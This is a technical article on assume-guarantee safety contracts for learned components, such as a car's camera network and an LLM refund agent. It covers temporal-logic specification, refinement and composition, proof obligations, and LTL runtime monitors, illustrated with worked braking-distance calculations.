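# Assume-guarantee safety contracts for learned components: temporal-logic specification, runtime monitoring and escalation

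## Learned components, traces and runtime monitors

An assume-guarantee safety contract states what one part of a system may assume about its surroundings and what it must do as long as that assumption holds. Computer scientists developed such contracts for conventional concurrent programs around 1980. More recently, researchers have applied them to learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images and a language-model agent that answers customers. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a contract for such an agent in plain words. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

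Engineers can write the assumption and the guarantee in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. A program called a runtime monitor can then check them while the system runs, and its result can trigger responses such as closer supervision, a switch to a simpler controller or a call to a human. Engineers check at runtime because methods that prove a program correct before anyone uses it work badly on large trained networks.

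### A car and a stationary vehicle

A car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle in its lane. The car can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop once braking begins. If half a second passes between the vehicle coming into view and the brakes acting, the car travels another 7.5 metres and needs 30 metres in total.

A camera network, the learned component, takes in images and reports a stationary vehicle ahead. A planner, which is ordinary software, uses these reports to decide when to brake. A radar-based emergency brake is the fallback, meaning a simpler, better-verified controller or procedure that takes over from the learned component. It does not use the camera images, so mud on the lens does not affect it.

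The camera network's environment is everything outside it that affects its inputs, such as the daylight, the rain, the lens and the paint on the vehicle ahead. It also includes the planner, because braking changes what the camera photographs next. With enough mud on the lens, the network cannot detect anything, however well it was trained. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes this point about open systems in general, which interact with surroundings that neither they nor their implementer controls. According to the paper, no such system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, so anyone who wants to deduce useful properties of one must also specify its environment, which is why the contract needs an assumption.

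### Traces, signals and verdicts

A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run. For the car, each entry might record whether the network reported a vehicle and whether the planner commanded the brakes. The theory usually works with infinite sequences. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, each produced from the previous one by a single indivisible action. If a run stops, they extend it by repeating its last state forever. They define a property as a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

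The car's speed and distance are signals, real-valued quantities that vary over time, rather than true-or-false values. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, gives an example that combines a true-or-false trigger with a continuous quantity. The quantity must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever the trigger rises, the quantity must come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The example concerns circuits, but a requirement that a car slow down within a set time after a warning, and then stay slow for a while, has the same form.

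A specification states precisely which traces are acceptable. A runtime monitor reads a trace as the system produces it and gives a verdict on whether the specification is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The monitor bases this verdict on a prefix, the part of the trace seen so far.

### One run against all runs

Proof before deployment aims to cover far more than a single run. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) starts from the observation that a program's text in principle determines everything the program will do, so deduction from the text can establish its properties for every permitted input. Hoare contrasted this with the common habit of trying a program on particular cases, fixing it where it fails and, after a reasonably wide variety of successes, believing that it will always work. He noted that a proof also depends on the compiler and hardware being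 correct. Model checking, a later relative of such proofs, uses a program to search the possible behaviours of a model of the system for a violation.

Monitoring cannot prove anything about runs that have not happened. Maler and Ničković treat the system as a black box that generates a finite set of behaviours, and the monitor checks each one individually. They call the method incomplete but recommend it because it catches faults. The black-box view is a considerable advantage for a learned component because the monitor needs no model of the network's internals. It also works on the deployed system in actual road and weather conditions.

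The weak point of runtime monitoring is timing, because a correct verdict can come too late. Suppose the gap is already down to 20 metres when the monitor establishes that the camera network has missed the vehicle. Even with immediate full braking, the car hits the vehicle at 5 m/s. To prevent a collision, a monitor needs a specification that fails while the car still has enough distance to brake.

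### Why a trained network has no complete specification

Proof methods apply to much of the car. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the components of an autonomous system into two groups. Established model-checking techniques can handle the controller and the dynamics. The sensor and the perception network are hard to analyze precisely, because such networks are large, opaque and sensitive both to small input changes and to shifts in the conditions of use.

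Apart from size, proofs about perception are difficult because nobody can fully write down the statement to be proved. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) uses "pedestrian" as an example. The input is an array of pixels, and a logical rule that gives a sufficient condition for something to be a pedestrian has to use other concepts, which also have no complete definition over pixels. The paper calls this the grounding problem. The same problem arises for "stationary vehicle", because a rule that mentions wheels and a rear window has to define those too. The paper proposes admitting other kinds of specification language, provided that their meaning is formally defined and that a machine can draw inferences from them.

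Researchers have tried several ways around the gap, but each creates another elsewhere. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers a network that turns front-camera pictures into driving commands. The method trains a second network to recognise stop signs and uses it in the first network's specification, so the possible positions, shapes and colours of stop signs need not be written out in logic. This makes requirements about stop signs expressible, but a proof is only as reliable as the second network, and the paper states that having adequate specification networks is essential. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) use the simulators that developers already have for training and testing. Their formulation covers every image the simulator could generate, far more than any test collection contains. However, a proof about the simulator does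 not establish that it could generate every image that will occur on a real road.

Much other work proves something narrower. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), researchers who cannot characterise a set of images fall back on properties that don't require them to, above all local robustness, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. For the camera network, local robustness around one photograph means that a little noise will not change the answer, even if that answer is wrong. The result does not extend to a photograph taken at dusk from another angle.

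*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that deep learning algorithms have the advantage of working without an explicit specification, which suits them to problems that nobody can specify in detail. The training data and network design take the place of the specification. The paper adds that developers can only partly specify the distribution of situations in the operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is meant to operate), so they can only partly specify the data they should collect.

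Testing has the same gap. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues stress, statistical tests cover only the examples seen. A camera network may find the vehicle in every one of 100,000 test images and still miss an overturned trailer against a low sun, if no image in the set resembled that scene. The test score supports an estimate of performance in conditions like those sampled, but it is very weak evidence about performance in other conditions, which nobody has listed.

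A contract does not provide the missing specification, but it can require less than a full one. Instead of defining a vehicle in pixels, it can relate the network's outputs to quantities that other parts of the car measure, such as distance and elapsed time, and state the conditions under which the guarantee holds. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes three families of approach. One places contracts around the learned components, another applies network verification to the perception network together with a model of the sensor, and the third replaces the learned parts with probabilistic abstractions. The paper fairly criticizes contracts for ensuring the system's safety when the components meet them but giving no measure of its safety when the components do not. *ScenicProver* (2025) partly addresses this by defining the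 probability that a trace satisfies the contract, given a distribution over traces. This probability depends on the distribution chosen, and it measures how often the contract fails but not what happens to the car afterwards.

### Safety and liveness

What a monitor can detect depends on the kind of property in the specification. Alpern and Schneider, who credit the distinction to a 1977 paper by Lamport, informally describe a safety property as the requirement that some "bad thing" never happens, for example that the car never touches the vehicle ahead. Formally, any run that violates a safety property has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable, so the violation occurs at an identifiable point. The term also covers requirements unrelated to physical harm, such as "the log file never exceeds one gigabyte".

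A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. For example, whenever a vehicle is ahead, the camera network eventually reports it. Every finite prefix of a trace can be continued in a way that satisfies this property. However long the network has failed to report the vehicle, it might still do so on the next frame, so no monitor can ever declare the property violated from the trace alone.

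This matters less for the car than it might seem, because eventual detection is useless at 15 m/s. The car needs detection within a deadline, say half a second, and the deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property: once half a second has passed without a report, the prefix already contains the violation. Doing nothing satisfies plain prohibitions but not deadlines, which limits a remark in the newsletter Computer Things that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there and does nothing. A camera network that never reports anything raises no false alarms, but it misses the reporting deadline whenever a vehicle appears. A contract for the network should therefore contain deadlines as well as prohibitions.

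Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Keep braking until the car stands still" requires that the car not release the brakes before it has stopped (safety) and that it eventually stop (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the given property and pairs it with the set of all runs except those that the safety property allows but the given property does not. A short topological argument shows that this second set is a liveness property. A runtime monitor can detect violations of the safety part, but it cannot detect violations of the liveness part unless someone adds a deadline.

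### Origins

The two-part form goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper, which builds on work by Floyd and introduces the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R is true when Q finishes, provided that it does finish. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer turned the pair into a software design method called design by contract, which he built into his programming language Eiffel. The caller of a routine must ensure the precondition, and the routine must then ensure the postcondition. Concurrent programs need more than this because their parts influence one another throughout the run. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions analogous to pre- and postconditions, and inferred the correctness of the network from the pairs. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining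 Specifications*, noted that the obvious form of such a pair, "if the environment satisfies the assumption, the system satisfies the guarantee", accepts a run in which the system breaks its guarantee first and the environment breaks the assumption afterwards.

Temporal logic entered computing separately, through Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli was concerned with operating systems and other programs that normally don't halt, and so have no final result to specify. He adapted a logic of tenses to express that something holds throughout a run, or that one situation eventually follows another. He set aside whether a response takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, though the car travels 15 centimetres in the first case and 150 metres in the second. Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 and designed it from the start for monitoring. It puts time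 intervals on the temporal operators, so it can express that difference, and it allows inequalities over real-valued signals.

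## What an assume-guarantee contract says

The definition of a contract does not depend on the logic used to write it. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) based their theory on sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete possible run, either a trace of discrete states or a group of signals over continuous time. A component is the set of behaviours it can show, and connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because a joint run has to be possible for both. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) places assume-guarantee contracts within a more general mathematical theory of contracts.

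### Implementations and environments

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours over the same variables, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definitions and extends contracts to requirements that hold with a stated probability. A component M implements the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning every behaviour of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. Equivalently, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A. An environment E is valid if E ⊆ A.

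For the camera network, let A be the runs in which nothing blocks the view of the lane for 60 metres. Let G be the runs in which the network reports every stationary vehicle within half a second of the vehicle coming within 40 metres. The view is either clear or blocked, and the report is either on time or late, which gives four kinds of run. The contract forbids only runs with a clear view and a late report.

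An engineer could write this guarantee as "the report is on time", "the report is on time and the view is clear", or "the report is on time or the view is blocked". Paired with the same A, all three forbid exactly the run with a clear view and a late report. They have the same implementations and the same valid environments, so they are the same contract. The third version is the saturated form, which Li and colleagues call canonical. It replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, the largest guarantee that leaves the contract unchanged. Without saturation, a direct comparison would suggest that the first two contracts differ, because the first guarantee is a strictly larger set than the second.

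A contract with a saturated guarantee still needs A, because A defines which environments are valid. If an engineer keeps G ∪ ¬A but replaces A with the set of all behaviours, the implementations stay the same. Every environment becomes valid, however, including one with mud on the lens, so nobody is responsible for keeping the lens clean.

A contract is consistent if at least one component implements it, which for a saturated contract means G is not empty. It is compatible if at least one environment is valid for it, which means A is not empty. Both tests are weak. For example, many traces satisfy the guarantee "report a vehicle exactly one frame before it comes into range", so G is not empty, but no real component can produce them reliably, because the environment decides what the next frame contains.

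Realisability is a stronger requirement. Some strategy must choose each output from the inputs so far and satisfy the contract whatever the environment does. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*, by Oca, Hermo and Bolotov, explains that a contract written in linear temporal logic is realisable exactly when the single formula A → G is. Deciding this is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Deciding whether any satisfying trace exists is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be a much lower complexity class.

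### Refinement

Refinement tells an engineer when one contract can replace another. For saturated contracts C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′), C refines C′, written C ≤ C′, when

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

The replacement accepts every environment that the old contract accepted and allows no behaviour that the old guarantee ruled out. For unsaturated pairs, *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) builds saturation into the definition, which requires A′ to imply A and G ∨ ¬A to imply G′ ∨ ¬A′.

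The two inclusions point in opposite directions and are easy to reverse. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, reverses both in its definition for a single pair of contracts, but its definition for a group of contracts, which the rest of the method uses, agrees with the direction given here.

A new camera network that needs only 50 metres of clear view and detects vehicles from 45 metres can replace the old one. Another network might detect vehicles from 80 metres but only in daylight. If the car also drives at night, that network's contract does not refine the old network's contract, regardless of its range.

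### The distance calculation

We can check refinement, meaning whether the camera network is good enough for the planner, by adding up distances. To stop from 15 m/s, the car needs the same 30 metres as before: 22.5 for braking and 7.5 for a reporting delay of up to 0.5 seconds (assuming the planner's own computing time is zero). The vehicle's reported position may be wrong by up to 2 metres, so the planner must assume the vehicle is 2 metres closer than reported, which raises the distance it needs to 32 metres. A network that guarantees detection from 40 metres leaves 8 metres to spare.

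The planner requires G′, the set of runs in which the report arrives while at least 24.5 metres of road remain (22.5 for stopping and 2 for the position error). The network guarantees G, the set of runs in which the report arrives with at least 32.5 metres remaining. Every run in G is also in G′, so refinement holds if the network's assumption covers the conditions in which the car drives.

Suppose the developers install a larger network with the same range and a delay of up to 1.2 seconds. The car covers 18 metres during the delay, so the planner needs 42.5 metres and refinement fails by 2.5 metres. G now contains a run in which the report arrives with 22 metres left, half a metre less than the car needs to stop even if the reported position is exact. The larger network may well score higher on test images, but that score doesn't measure the delay.

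The distance needed at speed v is v²/10 + v × delay + 2, in metres and seconds. The 2-metre position error is the value Goyal and colleagues used for InterFuser, an off-the-shelf AI driving agent they tested on a simulated highway. They also give its detection range as 20 metres. The last two rows of the table apply that range to the example car.

| Speed | Detection range | Delay | Distance needed | Left over |
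|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 40 m | 0.5 s | 32.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 40 m | 1.2 s | 42.5 m | −2.5 m |
| 14 m/s | 40 m | 1.2 s | 38.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 0.5 s | 32.0 m | −12.0 m |
| 11 m/s | 20 m | 0.5 s | 19.6 m | 0.4 m |

Slowing the car by 1 m/s restores refinement for the larger network. With a 20-metre range, the car would have to stay at about 40 km/h, which is too slow for a highway.

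### Composing contracts

When two components with saturated contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) run together, their joint contract has

guarantee G = G1 ∩ G2 and assumption A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2).

The guarantee is the intersection of G1 and G2 because a joint run must satisfy both. The outside world has to make both assumptions true, but only in runs that the two components can produce together. The assumption A is therefore the largest set for which A ∩ G1 ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 ∩ A2. The extra term ¬(G1 ∩ G2) adds only runs in which some component has broken its contract.

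In the car, the camera network assumes a clear view, and the planner assumes a report with at least 24.5 metres remaining. In every run with a clear view, either the network reports on time, which makes the planner's assumption true, or the network violates its contract. Both kinds of run belong to A, so the pair requires only a clear view from the outside world. The joint contract omits the planner's assumption about reports because the network guarantees it.

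The quotient works in reverse. It takes a target contract for the whole system and the contract of one part, and returns the least demanding contract for the missing part. If the target is "the car does not touch the stationary vehicle" and the planner and brakes are fixed, the quotient describes what the engineers must require from a camera supplier.

### Proof obligations for a parent and its parts

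Engineers often have the whole car's contract already and want to know whether the contracts they have drafted for its parts are enough. Goyal and colleagues use a test that Cimatti and Tonetta proved correct. Write nf(C) for the formula ¬A ∨ G, the saturated guarantee of a contract C = (A, G). The contracts C1, …, Cn refine the parent C exactly when these formulas are true of every trace:

1. nf(C1) ∧ … ∧ nf(Cn) → nf(C)
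2. for each part i, A ∧ (nf(Cj) for every other part j) → Ai

Formula 1 requires that the parts together deliver what the parent contract promises. Formula 2 requires that the parent's assumption and the other parts together make a given part's assumption true, and an engineer checks it once for each part. A parent with three parts therefore has four obligations. None of them refers to a part's implementation, so the inside of the neural network does not matter at this stage.

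For the car, suppose the parent contract assumes a clear view for 60 metres, a dry road and a speed of at most 15 m/s, which a separate speed limiter enforces. It guarantees that the car does not touch the stationary vehicle. The network assumes the clear view and the speed limit, and the brakes guarantee braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road. All three conditions come directly from the parent's assumptions. The planner assumes a report with at least 24.5 metres remaining, which follows from the network's guarantee by the distance calculation. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, this last obligation fails, which shows that the planner's assumption is the one the other parts do not support.

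Formula 1 also needs the laws of motion, since the contracts of the network, planner and brakes don't specify how far a braking car travels. Goyal and colleagues supply these laws by treating the physical world as another component with its own contracts. In their model, the car must brake whenever the gap is less than the braking distance plus 1 metre, and time advances in one-second steps. The model checker found a counterexample in which the car goes, in one step, from a gap where it doesn't yet have to brake to a gap shorter than its braking distance. A car at 15 m/s covers 15 metres in a step, so it can easily cross the 1-metre margin before the next step. Goyal and colleagues then added a contract for the physical world that rules this out. This completed the proof but made it depend on a statement about traffic that might not hold for real drivers.

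### False assumptions

With mud on the lens, a camera network that never reports anything still implements its contract, because all of its runs violate the assumption A. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is a serious objection to contracts for learned components, because these components are most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when an assumption is also likely to be false.

Checking compatibility helps very little, since it catches only assumptions that no environment could meet. The proof obligations help more, because Formula 2 requires the engineers to show what supports each part's assumption. The planner therefore cannot assume timely reports that no other part provides. Once the obligations hold, the only assumption without support inside the design is the parent's, about weather, roads and other drivers.

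No proof about the car can make that remaining assumption true. Goyal and colleagues checked their contracts on 288 simulations. The contract they had added to complete the proof failed in 146 of them because other cars cut in at unsafe distances, so the proof of safety did not apply to those runs. They kept the contract anyway and treated the failures as information about the traffic, which is reasonable for a test programme. A car on a public road also needs a runtime monitor that checks the assumption itself.

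Engineers can write a second contract for the case in which the first one guarantees nothing. It assumes that something blocks the view and guarantees that the network raises a "no view" flag within half a second. The right way to join the two is conjunction, which for saturated contracts takes the union of the assumptions and the intersection of the guarantees. The network must then report vehicles when the view is clear and raise the flag when it is blocked, so every run places some requirement on it.

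Narter and colleagues also define merging, an operation for requirements that must hold at the same time. Merging would be a mistake here because it intersects the assumptions. The merged contract would assume a view that is both clear and blocked, so no environment would be valid and every component would implement the contract.

### Circular assumptions

Suppose that the planner, rather than the separate device in the example so far, limits the car's speed. The camera network guarantees timely reports as long as the car stays at or below 15 m/s, since faster driving blurs the images. The planner guarantees that the car stays at or below 15 m/s as long as the reports are timely. Each assumption is the other component's guarantee, but that alone does not show that both guarantees hold.

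That conclusion does not follow from the definitions. If, throughout a run, the car drives too fast and the reports arrive late, both assumptions are false, so both components satisfy their contracts even though the car is unsafe. The obligations of Cimatti and Tonetta correctly reject the design because the network's assumption, that the car keeps to the limit, does not follow from formula 2, which establishes only that "the reports are late or the car keeps to the limit".

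Mutual assumptions become sound once the contracts take account of the order of events. Liu, Saoud and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, prove that every component in a network keeps its guarantee if three conditions hold:

1. Every component satisfies its guarantee at time zero.
2. For each component there is a fixed time δ > 0 such that, whenever its assumption has held up to some time t, its guarantee holds up to t + δ.
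3. For each component, the guarantees of the components that influence it imply its assumption.

The proof is by induction over time. At time zero all guarantees hold, so by condition 3 all assumptions hold, and by condition 2 all guarantees then hold until the smallest δ in the network has passed. The assumptions also hold over that interval, which extends the guarantees by another δ, and repeating this step covers all later times. The run in which both components fail from the start violates condition 1. They can't both fail later either, because one would have to fail before its own assumption had been false for long enough, which condition 2 excludes.

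The δ must not shrink as the run goes on. If the guarantees outlast the assumptions by half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, the steps never add up to more than one second, so the argument covers only the first second. Earlier work allowed δ to vary but required each guarantee to be a closed set, one that includes its boundary. Liu and colleagues use strict inequalities, whose sets are not closed, so they need a fixed δ.

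They also show how a designer can obtain one. Condition 2 holds if the signals change at a limited rate and the component keeps its guarantee even when its assumption is slightly exceeded. For the camera network, the designer would have to show that its reports remain timely up to 15.5 m/s. A car that gains at most 5 m/s every second takes at least 0.1 seconds to get from 15 to 15.5 m/s, so δ can be 0.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues establish such margins mathematically, for controllers whose equations they know. For a trained network, the evidence that it can handle the slightly blurrier images between 15 and 15.5 m/s will come mostly from tests.

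The theorem covers guarantees that restrict the state at each moment. It doesn't cover two components that each guarantee to act eventually once the other has acted, since both can wait forever without either violating its guarantee at any particular time. Deadlines help here too. Liu and colleagues turn "reach this value within 8 time units" into a band of permitted values that narrows until the target must have been reached, and the theorem applies to the band.

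### What tools compute

For contracts in temporal logic, most tools check what a designer has already written. Goyal and colleagues used OCRA, which generates the proof obligations for a parent and its parts and passes them to a model checker. This took a few seconds for their driving contracts. According to Narter and colleagues, AGREE verifies models of a system's architecture against its components' contracts, and CHASE looks for inconsistencies among requirements.

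Contracts can also reduce the work of proving the conventional parts correct. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) gives each component of a distributed protocol a contract and proves each contract with an invariant, a formula that stays true at every step of that component. Together, the invariants prove the whole system safe. The method worked, with some human help, on an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that Dardik and Kang describe as beyond existing automatic techniques.

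Pacti, an open-source tool, can calculate the contract of a pair of components from the contracts of each, or the contract of a missing part from those of the whole and the other part. Until recently it accepted only propositional logic and linear arithmetic, which cannot express time, so it could handle the distance calculation above but not a guarantee about what happens after a vehicle appears. In October 2026 Narter and colleagues extended it to Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a restricted part of linear temporal logic. A GR(1) assumption or guarantee has three kinds of clause: conditions on the start of the run, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often. A clause may refer to a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can express "within five frames".

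The difficult part is removing internal variables. The contract for camera and planner together should mention the road and the car's motion but not the messages between the two. Its assumptions about the outside world must therefore be sufficient for every value those messages could take, and its guarantees can include only what follows for all of those values. For temporal formulas, the exact result may not be expressible in GR(1). For example, suppose a contract requires that, for every signal p that is true infinitely often, p and s are true together infinitely often. Removing p leaves "from some point on, s is always true", because otherwise p could be true only when s is false. No combination of GR(1) clauses expresses that, so Pacti returns an approximation. The computed contract for a pair never guarantees more than the exact one, and the computed contract for a missing part never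 requires less.

Narter and colleagues tried the method on emergency braking, with a supervisor that issues speed commands and a vehicle that follows them to within 0.5 m/s. The supervisor's contract sets a warning zone for obstacles between 10 and 15 metres away and treats anything farther away as clear. When the road is clear, the supervisor may command a speed as low as one tenth of the obstacle distance per second. The vehicle's contract requires commands of at least 2 m/s while moving. At 18 metres the supervisor may therefore command 1.8 m/s, which the vehicle's contract does not allow. The conflict appears in neither contract alone. Pacti found it by computing their composition, which assumes that any obstacle is at least 20 metres away when the road is clear.

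That assumption excludes every distance between 15 and 20 metres. Under the example's speed limits, the car cannot cross this band in a single one-second step. Any car that approaches a stationary obstacle from further away therefore breaks the assumption as soon as the distance drops below 20 metres, and from then on the guarantee no longer applies. A designer should treat this as a fault to repair, for instance by starting the warning zone at 20 metres. Most of the numbers in the example are illustrative, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about any real braking system.

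Pacti also computed the contract for a missing supervisor. The supervisor must make progress when the road is clear and must never command a speed, in metres per second, greater than the obstacle distance in metres minus 1.5. This margin leaves 1 metre of clearance after a one-second step, even with the vehicle's 0.5 m/s tracking error. The two computations together took a median of 0.93 seconds.

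Removing more variables can take far longer. In tests with true-or-false variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than 10 minutes. With real-valued variables and linear arithmetic, removing up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. Looking further ahead in time also takes more computation, which matters for deadlines that span many camera frames.

Narter and colleagues compared Pacti's results with exact answers in 16,000 cases and found no unsound result. On the non-trivial cases, the conditions that Pacti computed by strengthening matched the exact answer 35.3% of the time, and those it computed by weakening matched 78.6%. Likewise, when Pacti's refinement check succeeds, refinement holds, but the check may fail only because the procedure did not find a proof. An engineer whose camera contract fails the check therefore still has to find out whether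 the contract or the procedure is at fault.

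## Linear temporal logic and its monitors

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of discrete steps, and at each step every basic statement is either true or false. For the camera network, a step is one frame. Let v be true in a frame if a stationary vehicle comes within 40 metres, and let r be true if the network reports a vehicle. The monitor must get v from a source other than the network it is checking, such as the radar. For an agent that answers customers, a step is one action, and the basic statements might be "refund" and "approval".

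### Operators and three requirements

LTL joins basic statements with the usual connectives, not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (→), and adds operators for time. At step i of an infinite trace they have these meanings:

- X φ ("next"): φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true at some step k, where k is i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true at step i or some later step.
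- G φ ("always"): φ is true at step i and every later step.

Next and until are enough to define the other two operators, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step.

| Name | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Response rule | The network eventually reports every vehicle | G(v → F r) |
| Deadline rule | The network reports every vehicle within two frames | G(v → (r ∨ X(r ∨ X r))) |
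| Ordering rule | No refund before approval | (¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund |

The deadline rule accepts a report in the same frame or either of the next two. The example uses a two-frame deadline for brevity. At 10 frames per second, the half-second deadline would be five frames.

The ordering rule, that no refund may come before an approval, is written ¬refund W approval. The operator W, called "weak until", makes this equivalent to (¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund. Without "∨ G ¬refund", the formula would also require an approval to come eventually, so an agent would violate it by serving a customer who never wants a refund. The rule restricts only what happens before the first approval, after which the agent may issue any number of refunds. An engineer who wants a new approval for each refund has to add G(refund → X(¬refund W approval)).

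### Verdicts on an unfinished run

These definitions need the whole infinite trace, but a monitor has only a prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), define the verdict on a prefix by considering every infinite continuation of it:

- true, if every continuation satisfies the formula;
- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

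This three-valued logic is called LTL3. A prefix with the verdict "true" is a good prefix, and one with the verdict "false" is a bad prefix. Both verdicts remain final as the prefix grows, because any full trace that begins with the extended prefix also begins with the original one.

The ordering rule can produce all three verdicts. The verdict is true if the approval comes first, whatever the agent does later. It is false if a refund comes first, and inconclusive until either happens. The version without "∨ G ¬refund" gets the same verdict on every prefix, since the two formulas differ only on infinite runs with neither a refund nor an approval.

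Bauer and colleagues stress that their verdicts come as early as is logically possible, but their definition also counts physically impossible continuations. If the car is 5 metres from a stationary vehicle and still travelling at 15 m/s, it can't avoid a collision. The verdict on "the car never touches the vehicle" still remains inconclusive until contact, because some sequence of future true and false values would satisfy the formula.

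The verdict on a compound formula doesn't follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the network has reported anything, the verdicts on F r and ¬F r are both inconclusive, but the verdict on F r ∨ ¬F r is true. A monitor therefore has to consider the formula as a whole.

### Runs that end

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) distinguishes a completed trace, such as a customer conversation that has ended, from a partial trace, which is a prefix of a run that continues. LTL on finite traces (LTLf), the subject of De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, applies to completed traces. It uses the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them over a trace with a last step. F φ requires φ at some step up to the end, G φ requires it at every step up to the end, and X φ is false at the last step because no next step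 exists.

When the run ends, every LTLf formula is either true or false. The response rule is true if the network has reported every vehicle by then. The two versions of the ordering rule can now differ. If a conversation ends with neither a refund nor an approval, ¬refund U approval is false and the full rule is true.

According to De Giacomo and Vardi, LTLf is less expressive than it first appears. For example, GF p ("p is true infinitely often") and FG p ("from some point on, p is always true") differ on infinite traces, but on finite ones both mean only that p is true at the last step. They propose a more expressive logic, LDLf, which they say requires essentially no extra computation.

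The finite-trace reading is also useful during a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use it in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* to split LTL3's inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false". Their monitor chooses between the two by evaluating the formula as though the run ended at the current step. For the response rule, the verdict is possibly false while a vehicle is waiting for a report and possibly true otherwise.

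These provisional verdicts can change back and forth, and they don't show how much time has passed. "Possibly false" looks the same one frame after a vehicle appears as it does a minute later, so this verdict would suit a status display or a log better than a braking decision.

### From formula to automaton

Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any LTL formula φ into a three-valued monitor. The procedure uses Büchi automata, finite-state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if at least one possible run on that trace visits marked states infinitely often.

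1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.
3. For each state, check whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace starting from there. States from which it could not are dead ends.
4. Reinterpret both machines as automata on finite traces that accept whenever they can be in a state that is not a dead end. The machine for φ now accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the machine for ¬φ accepts it exactly when some continuation violates φ.
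5. Make both machines deterministic, so that each prefix leads to exactly one state. The standard method creates a new state for each set of old states that the machine could be in.
6. Run the two machines side by side. Output "false" if the machine for φ rejects the prefix, "true" if the machine for ¬φ rejects it, and "inconclusive" if both accept. Then merge states that behave identically, which gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor.

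Suppose φ is ¬refund U approval. The machine for φ waits as long as no refund occurs, and an approval moves it to a state where it accepts anything. The machine for ¬φ waits as long as no approval occurs, and a refund without an approval moves it to a state where it accepts anything. Neither machine has dead ends. While both are waiting, such a refund leaves the machine for φ with no permitted move, so the monitor outputs "false". An approval does the same to the machine for ¬φ, so the monitor outputs "true". After merging, the monitor has three states, one for each verdict. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same shape, which forbids a C++ program from starting a new thread before it has finished initialising.

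### Rewriting the formula after each event

Another kind of monitor keeps the formula itself and updates it at every step. Bauer and colleagues mention two monitoring systems, Eagle and RuleR, that work by rewriting. The method depends on equivalences that separate the present from the future:

- G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ.
- F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ.
- φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)).

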